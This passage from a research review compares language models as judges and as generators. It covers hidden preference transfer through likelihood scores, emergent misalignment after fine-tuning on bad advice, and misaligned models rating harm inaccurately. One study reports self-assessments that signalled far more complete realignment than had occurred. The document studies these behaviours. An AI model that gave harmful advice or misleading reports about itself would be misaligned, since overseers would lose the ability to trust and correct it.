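For a list of $T$ tokens, this score equals the surprise score multiplied by $-T$. A program gives the judge the original writing prompt and the finished list, then adds up the log-probabilities of the list's tokens, without asking the judge for an opinion. The judge is therefore working as a generator, and the score measures how likely it would have been to write the list itself.

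To find the part of the score that depends on the animal, Kim and Choi compared judges in pairs. Each animal had eight judges, which differed only in the random seed of the fine-tuning or the wording of the system prompt. Subtracting a lemur judge's scores from a sloth judge's gives one difference per list, and the spread of these differences (their standard deviation) shows how much the two judges disagree about which lists are likelier. Let $V_{\text{diff}}$ be the average spread for pairs of judges with different animals, and $V_{\text{same}}$ the average for pairs with the same animal. The measure, which Kim and Choi call emission, is

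$$\Lambda = \log \frac{V_{\text{diff}}}{V_{\text{same}}}.$$

$\Lambda$ is zero if changing the animal makes no more difference than changing the seed or the wording. For example, if the spreads were 1.4 for different animals and 1.0 for the same animal, $\Lambda$ would be about 0.34.

This comparison includes a strict form of control training. The lemur and sloth judges are fine-tuned in the same way and format, with only the animal changed, so the general side effects of fine-tuning cancel when their scores are compared. Those side effects would otherwise hide the effect of the animal preference, because between 96% and 99.6% of the judges' effect on the scores is the same whichever animal they are trained to prefer.

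The experiment crossed six pairs of animals, two models, two ways of giving a judge the liking (fine-tuning or a system prompt) and two kinds of list (invented words or numbers), which made 48 combinations. Kim and Choi dropped two before any scoring, because only about 29% of the model's lists followed the format rules. In 45 of the remaining 46, the whole 95% interval for $\Lambda$ lay above zero. The exception was sloths and lemurs with fine-tuned Qwen judges scoring numbers, where $\Lambda$ was +0.004. On average, changing the animal increased the spread by about 40% for invented words and 10% for numbers. Fine-tuning had a weaker effect than the system prompt. The average $\Lambda$ was 0.12 for the fine-tuned Llama judges and 0.14 for the fine-tuned Qwen judges, compared with 0.23 and 0.37 for the prompted ones.

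Kim and Choi then used the scores as rewards to train a fresh copy of the model by reinforcement learning. In 17 of the 46 combinations, the copy's preference shifted detectably towards the judge's animal. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%.

### Letters and number sizes

With the invented words, the difference comes from spelling. In all 22 combinations that used them, the judges' scores favoured strings sharing letters with the judge's own animal, though the strength of this effect varied widely. Kim and Choi tested the cue directly with the fine-tuned Llama judges for otters and beavers. They replaced a letter found in neither animal's name with an "o" or a "t", which occur only in "otter". In 69% of 400 matched pairs, this raised the otter judge's score relative to the beaver judge's.

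For numbers, Kim and Choi identify size as the cue. Each animal shifts the judge towards larger or smaller numbers, and the order of the animals is unrelated to their actual sizes. This order also differs between Llama and Qwen, and between prompted and fine-tuned judges of the same model. At least among fine-tuned judges, each animal's effect is reproducible across seeds, with 98% or more of the variance lying between animals.

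The size of the numbers is a much weaker cue than spelling, however. For the judges that Kim and Choi used in training, the correlation between the score difference and the average number in a list stayed within about ±0.22. Average size therefore explains at most about 5% of the variation in the score difference, and something less obvious must explain the rest.

Two models with the same favourite animal barely agree on which lists to favour. Kim and Choi had judges built on other models score the same lists. The part of these judges' scores that depends on the animal had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the same part of the original judge's scores, even when the other model was a larger one from the same family. We would expect more agreement if the scores reflected a general taste for otters that all otter-loving models share. The result fits better with accidental associations between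 a word and other tokens, which differ from model to model.

### Replacing love with hate

If the scores reflected liking, replacing it with dislike should reverse them. Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in the system prompt and again measured how much each animal shifted the scores towards larger or smaller numbers. Across twelve animals, the new values correlated with the old ones at +0.86 for Llama and +0.75 for Qwen, whereas a reversal would have given a strongly negative correlation. When the prompt said only that the model had read about the animal, the correlations were +0.40 and +0.75. The direction of the effect therefore comes mostly from having the animal's name in the prompt.

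A stricter test used the same words in both judges' prompts and reversed only the attitudes. One prompt read "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other read "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." In the three combinations tested, all of which used numbers, $\Lambda$ fell from 0.103, 0.227 and 0.124 to 0.019, 0.036 and 0.008. The remaining effect depended largely on the phrasing, since judges given different paraphrases of the same attitude often favoured different lists.

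Fine-tuned judges are more relevant here, because only their weights have changed. Kim and Choi wrote new training data for these judges in which every item names both animals in the same words and only the preference differs. The resulting judges learned the preference, as shown by their choices on held-out comparisons. But on lists of invented words, their $\Lambda$ was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.19 to 0.21 for judges trained on one animal. The lists they favoured also had little in common with those the original judges favoured.

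The new items also differ from the old ones in structure, so balancing the words may not explain the whole drop. Still, the simplest reading is that training a model to say "otter" makes the letters of "otter" more probable elsewhere, and that the preference itself adds little. The effect did not vanish, so the preference may contribute slightly.

The study also tested a more worrying set of judges, whose system prompts stated a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive. All of them scored the lists differently from judges whose prompts stated a love of being polite, gentle or neutral, with $\Lambda$ between 0.15 and 0.64. The two prompts in each pair contain different adjectives, so the difference could again come from the words. No weights changed in these judges either.

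### From likelihood to verdict

A judge with a trained preference might still show it when asked directly which of two lists is better. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its main experiment resembles Kim and Choi's. A Qwen 2.5 7B judge with an animal-loving system prompt scores each number list by its log-likelihood under that prompt minus its log-likelihood under a neutral one. For each writing prompt, the highest-scoring of five lists becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected response for training a second copy of the model.

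In a preliminary variant, the judge stated its choice in text. Its preference then passed to the second copy more weakly, and not at all when the preference came only from a system prompt. This suggests that a bias in likelihoods can be largely absent from verdicts. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the second copy's preferences after training, and a stated choice is also a coarser signal than a likelihood. Measuring the probabilities of the two answer tokens would be a fairer test, and Kim and Choi's fine-tuned judges would be suitable for it.

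The difference between the probability a model assigns to a text and its verdict on that text matters more when the text is harmful. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. This produced emergent misalignment, or broadly harmful behaviour. They then measured how the training had changed the probabilities of fixed answers.

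Each test prompt comes with one harmful answer $y^m$ and one acceptable answer $y^a$. If $q_M(y)$ is the average log-probability per token that model $M$ gives an answer, the model's relative support for the harmful one is

$$S_M = q_M(y^m) - q_M(y^a),$$

and the effect of fine-tuning is $S_M$ minus the same quantity for the original model. On 50 pairs, the average shift was 0.45 nats for the medical model, 0.47 for the financial one and 0.41 for the sports one. Token for token, the harmful answers thus became 50% to 60% more probable relative to the acceptable ones. On ten further pairs, the shift was about 0.29 for all three models.

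These are changes in likelihood, and no model in the experiment gave an opinion on an answer. Apart from the averaging over tokens and the constant $\beta$, the shift is the difference in DPO's reward score between the two answers. The warning about treating that score as a verdict therefore applies here too. Haseeb and Tahir also caution that the shift does not directly estimate how often a model writes harmful answers. They report that separately for 168 other prompts, on which the three models gave misaligned answers between 27% and 35% of the time.

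### Ratings by misaligned models

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked misaligned models for ratings. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B with LoRA, each on one kind of bad example: insecure code, or bad advice on finance, medicine, extreme sports, law or security. Each copy answered 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities, and GPT-4o mini scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5. All six copies were clearly misaligned. When only the worst of ten attempts at each question was counted, 65% to 97% of their answers scored above 3.

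The copies then used the same five-point scale in three tasks. In the first two, each copy predicted the score a safety evaluator would give its own answer, once before writing the answer and once when shown it. In the third, it rated the harm of answers from all the models without being told which model wrote each one. Only the third task measures the model's own judgment, since a model could rate an answer harmless and still correctly predict that an evaluator would rate it harmful.

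All six copies gave harmful answers lower scores than GPT-4o mini had and harmless answers higher scores, so they were not simply more lenient. The pattern was the same for a copy's own answers and for other models', and seeing its own answer improved a copy's predictions only modestly. The copy trained on risky financial advice was the most extreme, with a median error of about +2 on answers that GPT-4o mini had scored 1.

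A judge that scored every answer "3" would produce that same error of +2, along with an error of −2 on the most harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a "malicious" model might treat harmful advice as normal and harmless advice as odd, but they accept that they cannot distinguish this misalignment from regression to the mean, in which an unreliable judge's scores drift towards the middle of the scale.

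Comparing scores for harmful and harmless answers would help distinguish a lenient judge from a confused one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model gives harmless answers an average of 1.2 and harmful ones 4.6. A fine-tuned judge that has become lenient might give 1.0 and 3.4, and one that has become confused might give 2.6 and 3.4. Both underrate the harmful answers by the same amount, but the confused judge also overrates the harmless ones. The six copies look more like the confused judge. But all the raters in the third task were misaligned models, and the judge shift can't be calculated without the original model's ratings of the same answers. A control copy fine-tuned on good advice would also be needed, because LoRA training on long answers may make any model worse at replying with a single digit.

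### Admitting to being harmful

Admissions of harmfulness change much more clearly. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. It then "realigned" each model by training it on the same questions or tasks with correct answers or secure code.

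At each stage, the models assessed themselves on six scales, such as good or evil and harmless or harmful. They did this by choosing one of two labels, giving a number, marking a graded scale, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. The average self-assessment, from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after realignment. Across 15 models, self-assessment and measured harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79.

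Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of their own behaviour and that developers could question models about their safety. But with realignment, the trivia models' measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-assessed harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. A developer who relied on the self-assessments would have thought the realignment far more complete than it was.

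Another possible explanation for the trivia results is that the models learned to answer questions wrongly. Such a model may give the wrong answer when asked whether it is good or evil, and this would count as an admission. The trivia models' answers about hypothetical scenarios are consistent with this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices averaged 0.92 towards the harmful option, compared with 0.19 for the models trained on insecure code.

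Weckauff and colleagues found that whether a model identifies itself as misaligned depends heavily on its training data. They gave each model descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. The Qwen copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice chose the aligned system every time, although the legal and security copies were among the most harmful. They call the first group "coherent-persona" models and the second "inverted-persona" models.

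In a second task, each model was given its own answer and an alternative, and picked the one it would be more likely to produce. The alternative always had the opposite level of harm, so the task can measure whether a model picks harmful or harmless answers, but not whether harmful fine-tuning weakens self-recognition. The table gives Weckauff and colleagues' results from repeating both tasks with Llama 3.1 70B.

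| Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on | Chose the misaligned system | Claimed its own harmful answers | Claimed its own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |

The first three models produced only six to eight harmless answers each, so their figures in the last column are very uncertain. The split between the two groups is otherwise clear, and it was sharper in Qwen. Nobody yet knows which property of the training data causes the split.

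The inverted group contradicts the results of Vaugrante and colleagues less than it seems to. When the inverted Qwen copies rated themselves on a scale of alignment, their scores rose from the original model's 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged a similar 0.36. A graded scale can show a partial shift that a choice between two extreme descriptions hides.

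More importantly for judging, the copies that called themselves misaligned rated harm in much the same way as those that called themselves aligned, and were not noticeably more lenient. A model's admission that it is misaligned is therefore a poor guide to how it will grade. Weckauff and colleagues also point out that the admission doesn't require any insight into the model's own workings, because a model that has learned to answer as a malicious character can stay in character when asked about itself.

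They also looked for the difference in the models' internal activations. They computed one direction that separates harmful from harmless answers and another that separates self-reports of misalignment from self-reports of alignment. The two directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that a model represents harmful conduct and self-description separately. But the same was true of the coherent copies, so this can't explain why the two groups differ. The first direction was also computed from long answers and the second from short self-assessments, and this difference in the text may be enough to separate them.

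### Removing the weights that produce harm

Changing a model's weights tests more directly whether producing and recognising harm depend on the same parts of the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for weights that a model needs to write harmful answers, set them to zero, and tested what else the model could still do. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5.

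The search starts from harmful answers that the model gave after the researchers had disabled its safeguards. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's loss on such an answer, which is low when the model finds the answer probable. Setting a weight $W$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$-W \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}.$$

If this value is large and positive, removing the weight makes the harmful answer much less probable. Orgad and colleagues ranked the weights by this value, then removed from the list any that also mattered for a set of ordinary, harmless tasks. They pruned the weights left on the list, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000.

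Pruning sharply reduced harmful output, even under attacks that normally bypass a model's safeguards. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Pruning largely preserved the models' ability to refuse harmful requests, explain why a request is harmful, and tell harmful requests from benign ones. Orgad and colleagues then used the same method to find the weights behind each of these three abilities, and these sets overlapped little with one another or with the pruned weights. Conversely, removing the weights for refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact.

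To test the pruned models' surviving abilities, the researchers had to write the first words of the reply for them, because the models tended to refuse even when the prompt only asked them to detect or explain harm. A developer who used a pruned model as a judge of harm without doing this might have seen mostly refusals and wrongly concluded that it could no longer recognise harm.

The method is somewhat biased towards finding that abilities are separable, because it spares any weight that matters for general tasks. If writing and recognising harmful text both rely on general knowledge of language, those shared weights stay in place. But the harmless tasks contained no safety-related prompts, so the method did not directly protect weights used specifically for recognising harm. Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove factual knowledge with the same technique and could not separate it from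 other abilities, which makes it less likely that the technique finds a separate set of weights for every ability.

The separation may be a product of training. In models that had not yet had alignment training, Orgad and colleagues could not remove harmful output as cleanly without damaging general ability. When they tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training, a separation beyond refusal first appeared with DPO. How much the generator and judge roles rely on the same parts of a model may therefore change during alignment training.

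These results show that a model can lose most of its ability to write harmful answers and still recognise harm. The two abilities must depend on at least some different weights, though they share most of what makes the model work. The pruned weights are necessary for harmful output but far from sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights stops functioning. So a change in harmful conduct need not change harm ratings, and any shift in the judge's ratings after harmful fine-tuning has to be measured. Fine-tuning also works very differently from pruning. The LoRA adapters in the study by Weckauff and colleagues acted on every attention and feed-forward layer, and could easily have altered weights that serve recognition.

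Emergent misalignment seems to depend on another set of weights. When Orgad and colleagues removed this set before fine-tuning a model on bad advice, the model still learned to give the bad advice but became much less harmful on other subjects. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect. The finding that recognition survives pruning therefore may not extend to emergently misaligned models. Detection is also easier than grading, because a model can sort harmful requests from benign ones perfectly and still give every harmful answer a 3 instead of a 5. To test whether the weights that spread the misalignment also change a model's verdicts, one could have the model rate the same fixed answers before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, with and without the pruning.

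## Training answer checking and testing problem solving

In the experiments so far, researchers trained a model to generate text or to recognise authorship, then tested whether its judging changed. The reverse experiment trains a model to check answers and then tests how well it solves problems. Mathematics suits this because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. The same program can label solutions for training and score the solutions the model writes afterwards, so no language model is needed as a grader.

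### Rewarding only the verdict

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Yuxin Chen, Yu Wang and colleagues trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. One copy practised solving problems and the other practised checking solutions. Both copies trained by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems.

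In each step of the checking run, the model first attempts 128 problems eight times each, giving 1,024 solutions. A program marks each solution right or wrong by its final answer. It then discards solutions that are malformed, too long or without a single final answer, along with every problem that the model got wrong all eight times. From the rest it picks 128 solutions, half right and half wrong, to a varied set of problems. Without this balance, a weak model could earn most of the reward by calling everything wrong. Finally, the model reads each chosen solution with its problem and gives eight separate verdicts. Only verdicts that match the program's label earn a reward, so the model gets none for writing correct solutions.

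The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each response against the others given to the same prompt. If $r_{i,j}$ is the reward for the $j$-th verdict on solution $i$, the advantage of that verdict is

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

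Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and six of the eight are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training raises the probability of each right response and, with a larger weight, lowers the probability of each wrong one. If all eight verdicts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution. The advantage applies to every token of a response, including any reasoning before the verdict.

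In the table, solving accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. Checking accuracy is measured on the same solutions for every judge, all written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Trained on | Solving accuracy | Tokens per solution | Checking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Nothing | not reported | not reported | 45.6% |
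| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Checking | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | Nothing | not reported | not reported | 59.8% |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | Checking | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Nothing | not reported | not reported | 64.5% |
| 7B | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Checking | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained to check answers solved problems about as accurately as models trained to solve them, and wrote shorter solutions. The two 7B models have similar average scores partly because larger differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. The model trained to check answers was 3.8 points ahead on MATH500 but 6.4 points behind on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so that gap is about two problems.

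### The missing baseline

The comparison over six benchmarks leaves out the untrained models' solving accuracy, so a tie between the two kinds of training could mean that both copies improved a lot or that neither did.

A separate test by Yuxin Chen and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence for the smallest model. Each version attempted every problem 32 times, and its most common answer counted as its final one. Averaged over four of the benchmarks, the untrained model scored 23.1%, the solving-trained copy 23.4% and the checking-trained copy 25.1%. Voting may hide some of the improvement, because a model that learns to give its usual answer more consistently can do better on single attempts without changing the vote. Still, solving practice seems to have done little for this model, so the checking-trained copy needed little improvement to match the solving-trained one.

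The GRPO formula may partly explain the checking-trained copy's lead. When a small model fails all eight attempts at a problem, each attempt has an advantage of zero, so the solving run learns nothing from that problem. The checking run excludes such problems and always trains on a balanced mix, while the description of the solving run mentions no such filter. This difference should favour checking most in the weakest models. The lead shrinks as model size increases, from 1.5 points to 1.0 and then to −0.5, but three models are too few to confirm the explanation.

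*VeriThinker* (Zigeng Chen, Xinyin Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough baseline for the 7B model, measuring the untrained model's accuracy on MATH500 at 78.6%. The copies in the newer study scored 70.9% after solving practice and 74.7% after checking practice. The two studies sampled answers with the same settings, but a different prompt or a stricter program for extracting the final answer could account for several points of the difference. Training may have lowered both copies' accuracy on this benchmark, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

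In Zigeng Chen and colleagues' measurements, the untrained 7B model used 635 tokens per MATH500 problem, the checking-trained copy 783 and the solving-trained copy 2,437. Solving practice probably made the solutions much longer, while checking practice left them roughly the same length. Yuxin Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the checking-trained model learning when to check its work and so using fewer unnecessary words, but their table compares the two trained copies only with each other, not with the untrained model.

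### A larger model with a baseline

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, do report the untrained scores, where "untrained" means without reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, and first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, which is generator training. Every version they compare, including the untrained one, went through this first stage.

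For the judging stage, the fine-tuned model and a second model, MiMo-7B RL, each attempted every problem eight times. The researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. The judge saw the tidy solution a model wrote after its long private reasoning, but not the reasoning. It wrote an analysis and then a verdict of 1 or 0, and the reward depended only on the verdict. In the solving stage, the reward depended on the final answer.

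| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Tokens per mathematics solution | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% |
| Solving only, 250 steps | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% |
| Judging only, 145 steps | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% |
| Judging for 145 steps, then solving for 105 | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% |
| Judging and solving mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% |

Duo and colleagues compare the judging-only version, which trains the model in just one role, with their two-stage method. The judging-only version scores 3.9 points lower in mathematics, and they conclude that better judging does not reliably lead to better solving. However, it scores 1.9 points higher than the untrained model. Solving practice gained 2.1 points and took 105 more steps. The 1.9-point gain is better evidence than the Qwen2.5 results that checking practice can raise solving accuracy, because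 the untrained model's accuracy was measured. The size of the gain is uncertain because almost half of the total came from a single competition, HMMT February 2025, and Duo and colleagues do not report repeating the training.

The gain was larger outside mathematics, at 3.3 points, even though every training problem was mathematical. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.9% on a test of following instructions, from 57.4% to 61.4% on programming and from 63.0% to 66.9% on graduate-level science questions. Training probably changed something more general, perhaps how the model reads a prompt or uses its reasoning. If the model had mainly learned what a valid mathematical argument looks like, one would expect mathematics to benefit most. The study doesn't measure any version's accuracy as a judge, so how much the model's judging improved is also unclear.

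Training a model only to judge answers left the length of its mathematics solutions almost unchanged. Solutions became much shorter only when the model was trained first to judge and then to solve. Duo and colleagues report a 42% reduction, which is the average of the percentage reductions on the five benchmarks. The average number of tokens fell by 37%.

The two-stage result doesn't isolate the effect of judging on solving, because the final model practised both. But its advantage over solving alone can't come from extra training steps, since both versions had 250 in total. Yuxin Chen and colleagues tried the same order with their three smaller models, using 400 steps of checking followed by 600 of solving. The averages were 21.6%, 29.1% and 38.7%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for 1,000 steps of solving. Starting with checking helped the two smallest models slightly and didn't help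 the third. Alternating between the roles did better, at 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

### From solving to checking

Yuxin Chen and colleagues also claim an asymmetry, in which learning to check improves solving but learning to solve does not improve checking. On the fixed solutions, solving practice changed checking accuracy by +0.37 points in the 1.5B model, −4.63 in the 3B model and +4.38 in the 7B model. Checking practice raised it by 16.73, 5.87 and 5.04 points, respectively.

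The claim fits the two smaller models but not the largest, the 7B. There, training on solving improved checking 87% as much as training on checking did, even though the solving data contained no verdicts. The results across the three sizes (a rise, a fall and a rise) show no trend, but the 7B result rules out a general rule that training on solving leaves checking unchanged.

The 1.5B model is also weaker evidence than it looks. A lack of transfer means little unless the solving practice worked, and the voting test suggests that it barely did. The checking scores are hard to interpret too, because the untrained 1.5B model judged only 45.6% of the solutions correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may have strongly favoured one verdict, and training on an even mix of labels could correct that bias without making the model any better at finding errors. The study doesn't give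 the share of correct solutions in the test set, so we can't tell how a judge that always gave the same verdict would have scored.

A second test suggests that training on checking produced usable judgements. When each 1.5B copy weighted its 32 answers by its own verdicts as well as by votes, the checking-trained copy gained 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench. For the untrained and solving-trained copies, the verdicts made little difference or lowered the score. The checking-trained copy also gained 3.4 points on AIME 2025, equivalent to one problem.

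The clearest support for the asymmetry comes from a model that answers questions about images. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B for choosing the better of two answers in 40,000 comparisons. This is judge training, but the labels record the preferences of people or GPT models, which is a looser standard than correctness. They compared the result with ThinkLite-VL-7B, which was trained from the same model by reinforcement learning on 70,000 problems. The original model and both trained versions reasoned before they answered.

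| Version | Average on 22 answering benchmarks | Average on 2 judging benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Trained on judging | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Trained on solving | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Training the model to judge answers improved its answering almost as much as training it to answer did, but training it to answer made it worse at judging. The two runs used different questions and different amounts of data, which could explain some of this. However, the answering run did improve answering, so the decline in judging is hard to attribute to failed training.

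In other settings, practice at solving has improved judging. In the software study by Mohsin and colleagues, rewarding only correct repairs raised the model's accuracy as a judge of repairs by 3.5 points. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Qwen3-8B became marginally better at checking its own mathematics after reinforcement learning on solving, as measured by how many problems it got right after revising. Practice at solving can therefore improve or worsen judging, and its effect is usually smaller than that of practice at judging itself. The evidence supports this weaker claim much better than it supports the asymmetry.

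### Whether checking contains solving

The main objection to all these results is that rewarding a judge for a correct verdict also reinforces any solution it wrote while reaching that verdict, so the model may have practised solving problems. The same issue makes reasoning judges hard to classify.

The objection applies especially to the work of Yuxin Chen and colleagues. Their formula rewards the reasoning trace together with the final output. Their notation also separates a solution's reasoning from its final answer and includes only the answer in the judging prompt. If the actual prompt matches the notation, the judge receives a problem and a bare answer such as "42". With no steps to inspect, it can hardly check the answer without solving the problem. But elsewhere they describe judging a "solution", so the prompt may have included the steps.

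*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models judge answers better on questions they can answer themselves, as they should if judging consists of solving the problem and comparing answers. Eleven models with no special training as judges answered questions from 21 tasks and, separately, judged other models' answers to the same questions, reasoning in writing both times. Across individual questions, the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly was weak once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the judged answer was correct. It rose by 0.35 on average when they gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. Untrained judges therefore don't seem to make much use of their ability to solve the problem unless the prompt includes their own answer.

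Rewarding judges for their verdicts may teach them to solve the problems themselves. The judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning learned to write their own reference answers, and a judge of mathematics has the same incentive. Training on written critiques may also teach problem solving, because a critique that explains where a solution went wrong may go on to work out the right one. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of flawed solutions beat models trained to imitate correct solutions by 4% to 10% on six mathematics benchmarks, but GPT-4o was stronger than the models being trained.

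Several experiments could separate checking from solving. The simplest is to train the judge to give its verdict without reasoning first. Another keeps the reasoning but assigns the labels at random, so that any improvement must come from something other than learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones. One could also count how often the judges' reasoning contains an independent solution, or leave those passages out of the loss. Zigeng Chen and colleagues ran the first experiment. They also tried random labels, but only on verdicts without reasoning, and all their training was supervised fine-tuning.

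### Verdicts without reasoning

*VeriThinker* aimed to shorten the solutions of reasoning models, which often check steps that were already correct. Zigeng Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three such models, which had been made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They trained the models only as judges, in a single stage. Each of about 350,000 prompts contained a problem and a solution by one of five small Qwen2.5 models, and the target was one of two fixed sentences, saying either that every step was correct or that there might be mistakes. Only the tokens of this sentence counted towards the loss, so the models never practised writing any part of a solution.

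Their solutions became shorter anyway. The table gives averages over MATH500 and the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3% | 64.0% | −30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2% | 74.3% | −34% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 55.5% | −24% |

Three of the nine scores behind these averages fell, each by at most 0.7 points. Training models to generate shortened solutions saved a similar number of tokens but lowered average accuracy by about 5 to 9 points.

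Four further versions of the training data, all used with the 7B model, show that the effect depends on a consistent link between verdicts and correctness. One reduced the verdicts to "Yes" and "No". Another swapped the two verdicts, so the model learned to approve wrong solutions and reject right ones. A third replaced the verdicts with "North" and "South". All three shortened the model's MATH500 solutions about as much as the original data had, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. The fourth assigned verdicts at random and did not shorten the solutions.

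The random version is a closely matched control because it uses the same problems, solutions and replies. It did not shorten solutions, so the effect can't come from getting used to brief replies or from fine-tuning in general. The swapped version shows that the model only has to learn to tell correct and incorrect solutions apart, not to approve of the correct ones.

Zigeng Chen and colleagues then examined how judge training might affect problem solving. Reasoning models often begin a check with the word "Wait". The researchers took 50 correct solutions, cut each off before its first "Wait", and measured the probability that the model would write that word next. Judge training lowered this probability considerably. When they put an error into each text, for example by changing 3 × 7 = 21 to 3 × 7 = 27, the judge-trained model was about 1% more likely than the original to write "Wait". The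 model trained on shortened solutions had become less likely to write it with or without an error, which may be why it lost accuracy.

Yuxin Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different test. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, then asked models to continue from there. The 7B model trained to check answers reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve problems did only marginally better. This fits the idea that checking practice teaches a model to notice errors in its own work. But the test also resembles the training task, in which the model read flawed solutions thousands of times, so the result is weaker evidence about problems the model starts from scratch.

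*VeriThinker* answers the objection for solution length by showing that judge training can change how a model solves problems even when the training contains no written solving to imitate or repeat. The network may still have to work out part of the answer internally before it gives even a one-word verdict. But any competent check requires that computation, so counting it as "solving" does not reveal a flaw in the experiment.

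The answer is less complete for accuracy. The random-label test used one model and one benchmark, on which ordinary training had raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 94.0% to 94.8%, so there was hardly any gain for the control to remove. Models that write short solutions had more room to improve. After the same kind of training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 78.6% to 80.2% on MATH500, and two models specialised in mathematics rose by 2.6 and 3.2 points. All three also gained between 0.5 and 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. These gains were measured against a proper baseline and came from training that included no solving practice, but Zigeng Chen and colleagues don't report random-label runs for these models.

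It is also hard to say how much better the models became at judging, because the study gives no figures for the judges before training. After training, the three reasoning models correctly judged between 87% and 91% of the MATH500 solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model gets about 85% of the problems right, so a judge that approved every solution would have scored nearly as well.

The studies disagree most about solution length. Training models to give verdicts without reasoning shortened the solutions of those that tend to check too much, but training them to give verdicts after a written analysis, as in *JudgeRLVR*, did not. Rewarding a judge for careful written analysis would not obviously make its other writing shorter, and Duo and colleagues suggest that the model may even learn to write out more of its checks. Model size also matters. Zigeng Chen and colleagues report that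 their method fails with reasoning models of about 1.5 billion weights, which forget too much during fine-tuning. In the study by Yuxin Chen and colleagues, however, the 1.5B model had the largest advantage over its copy trained to solve problems.

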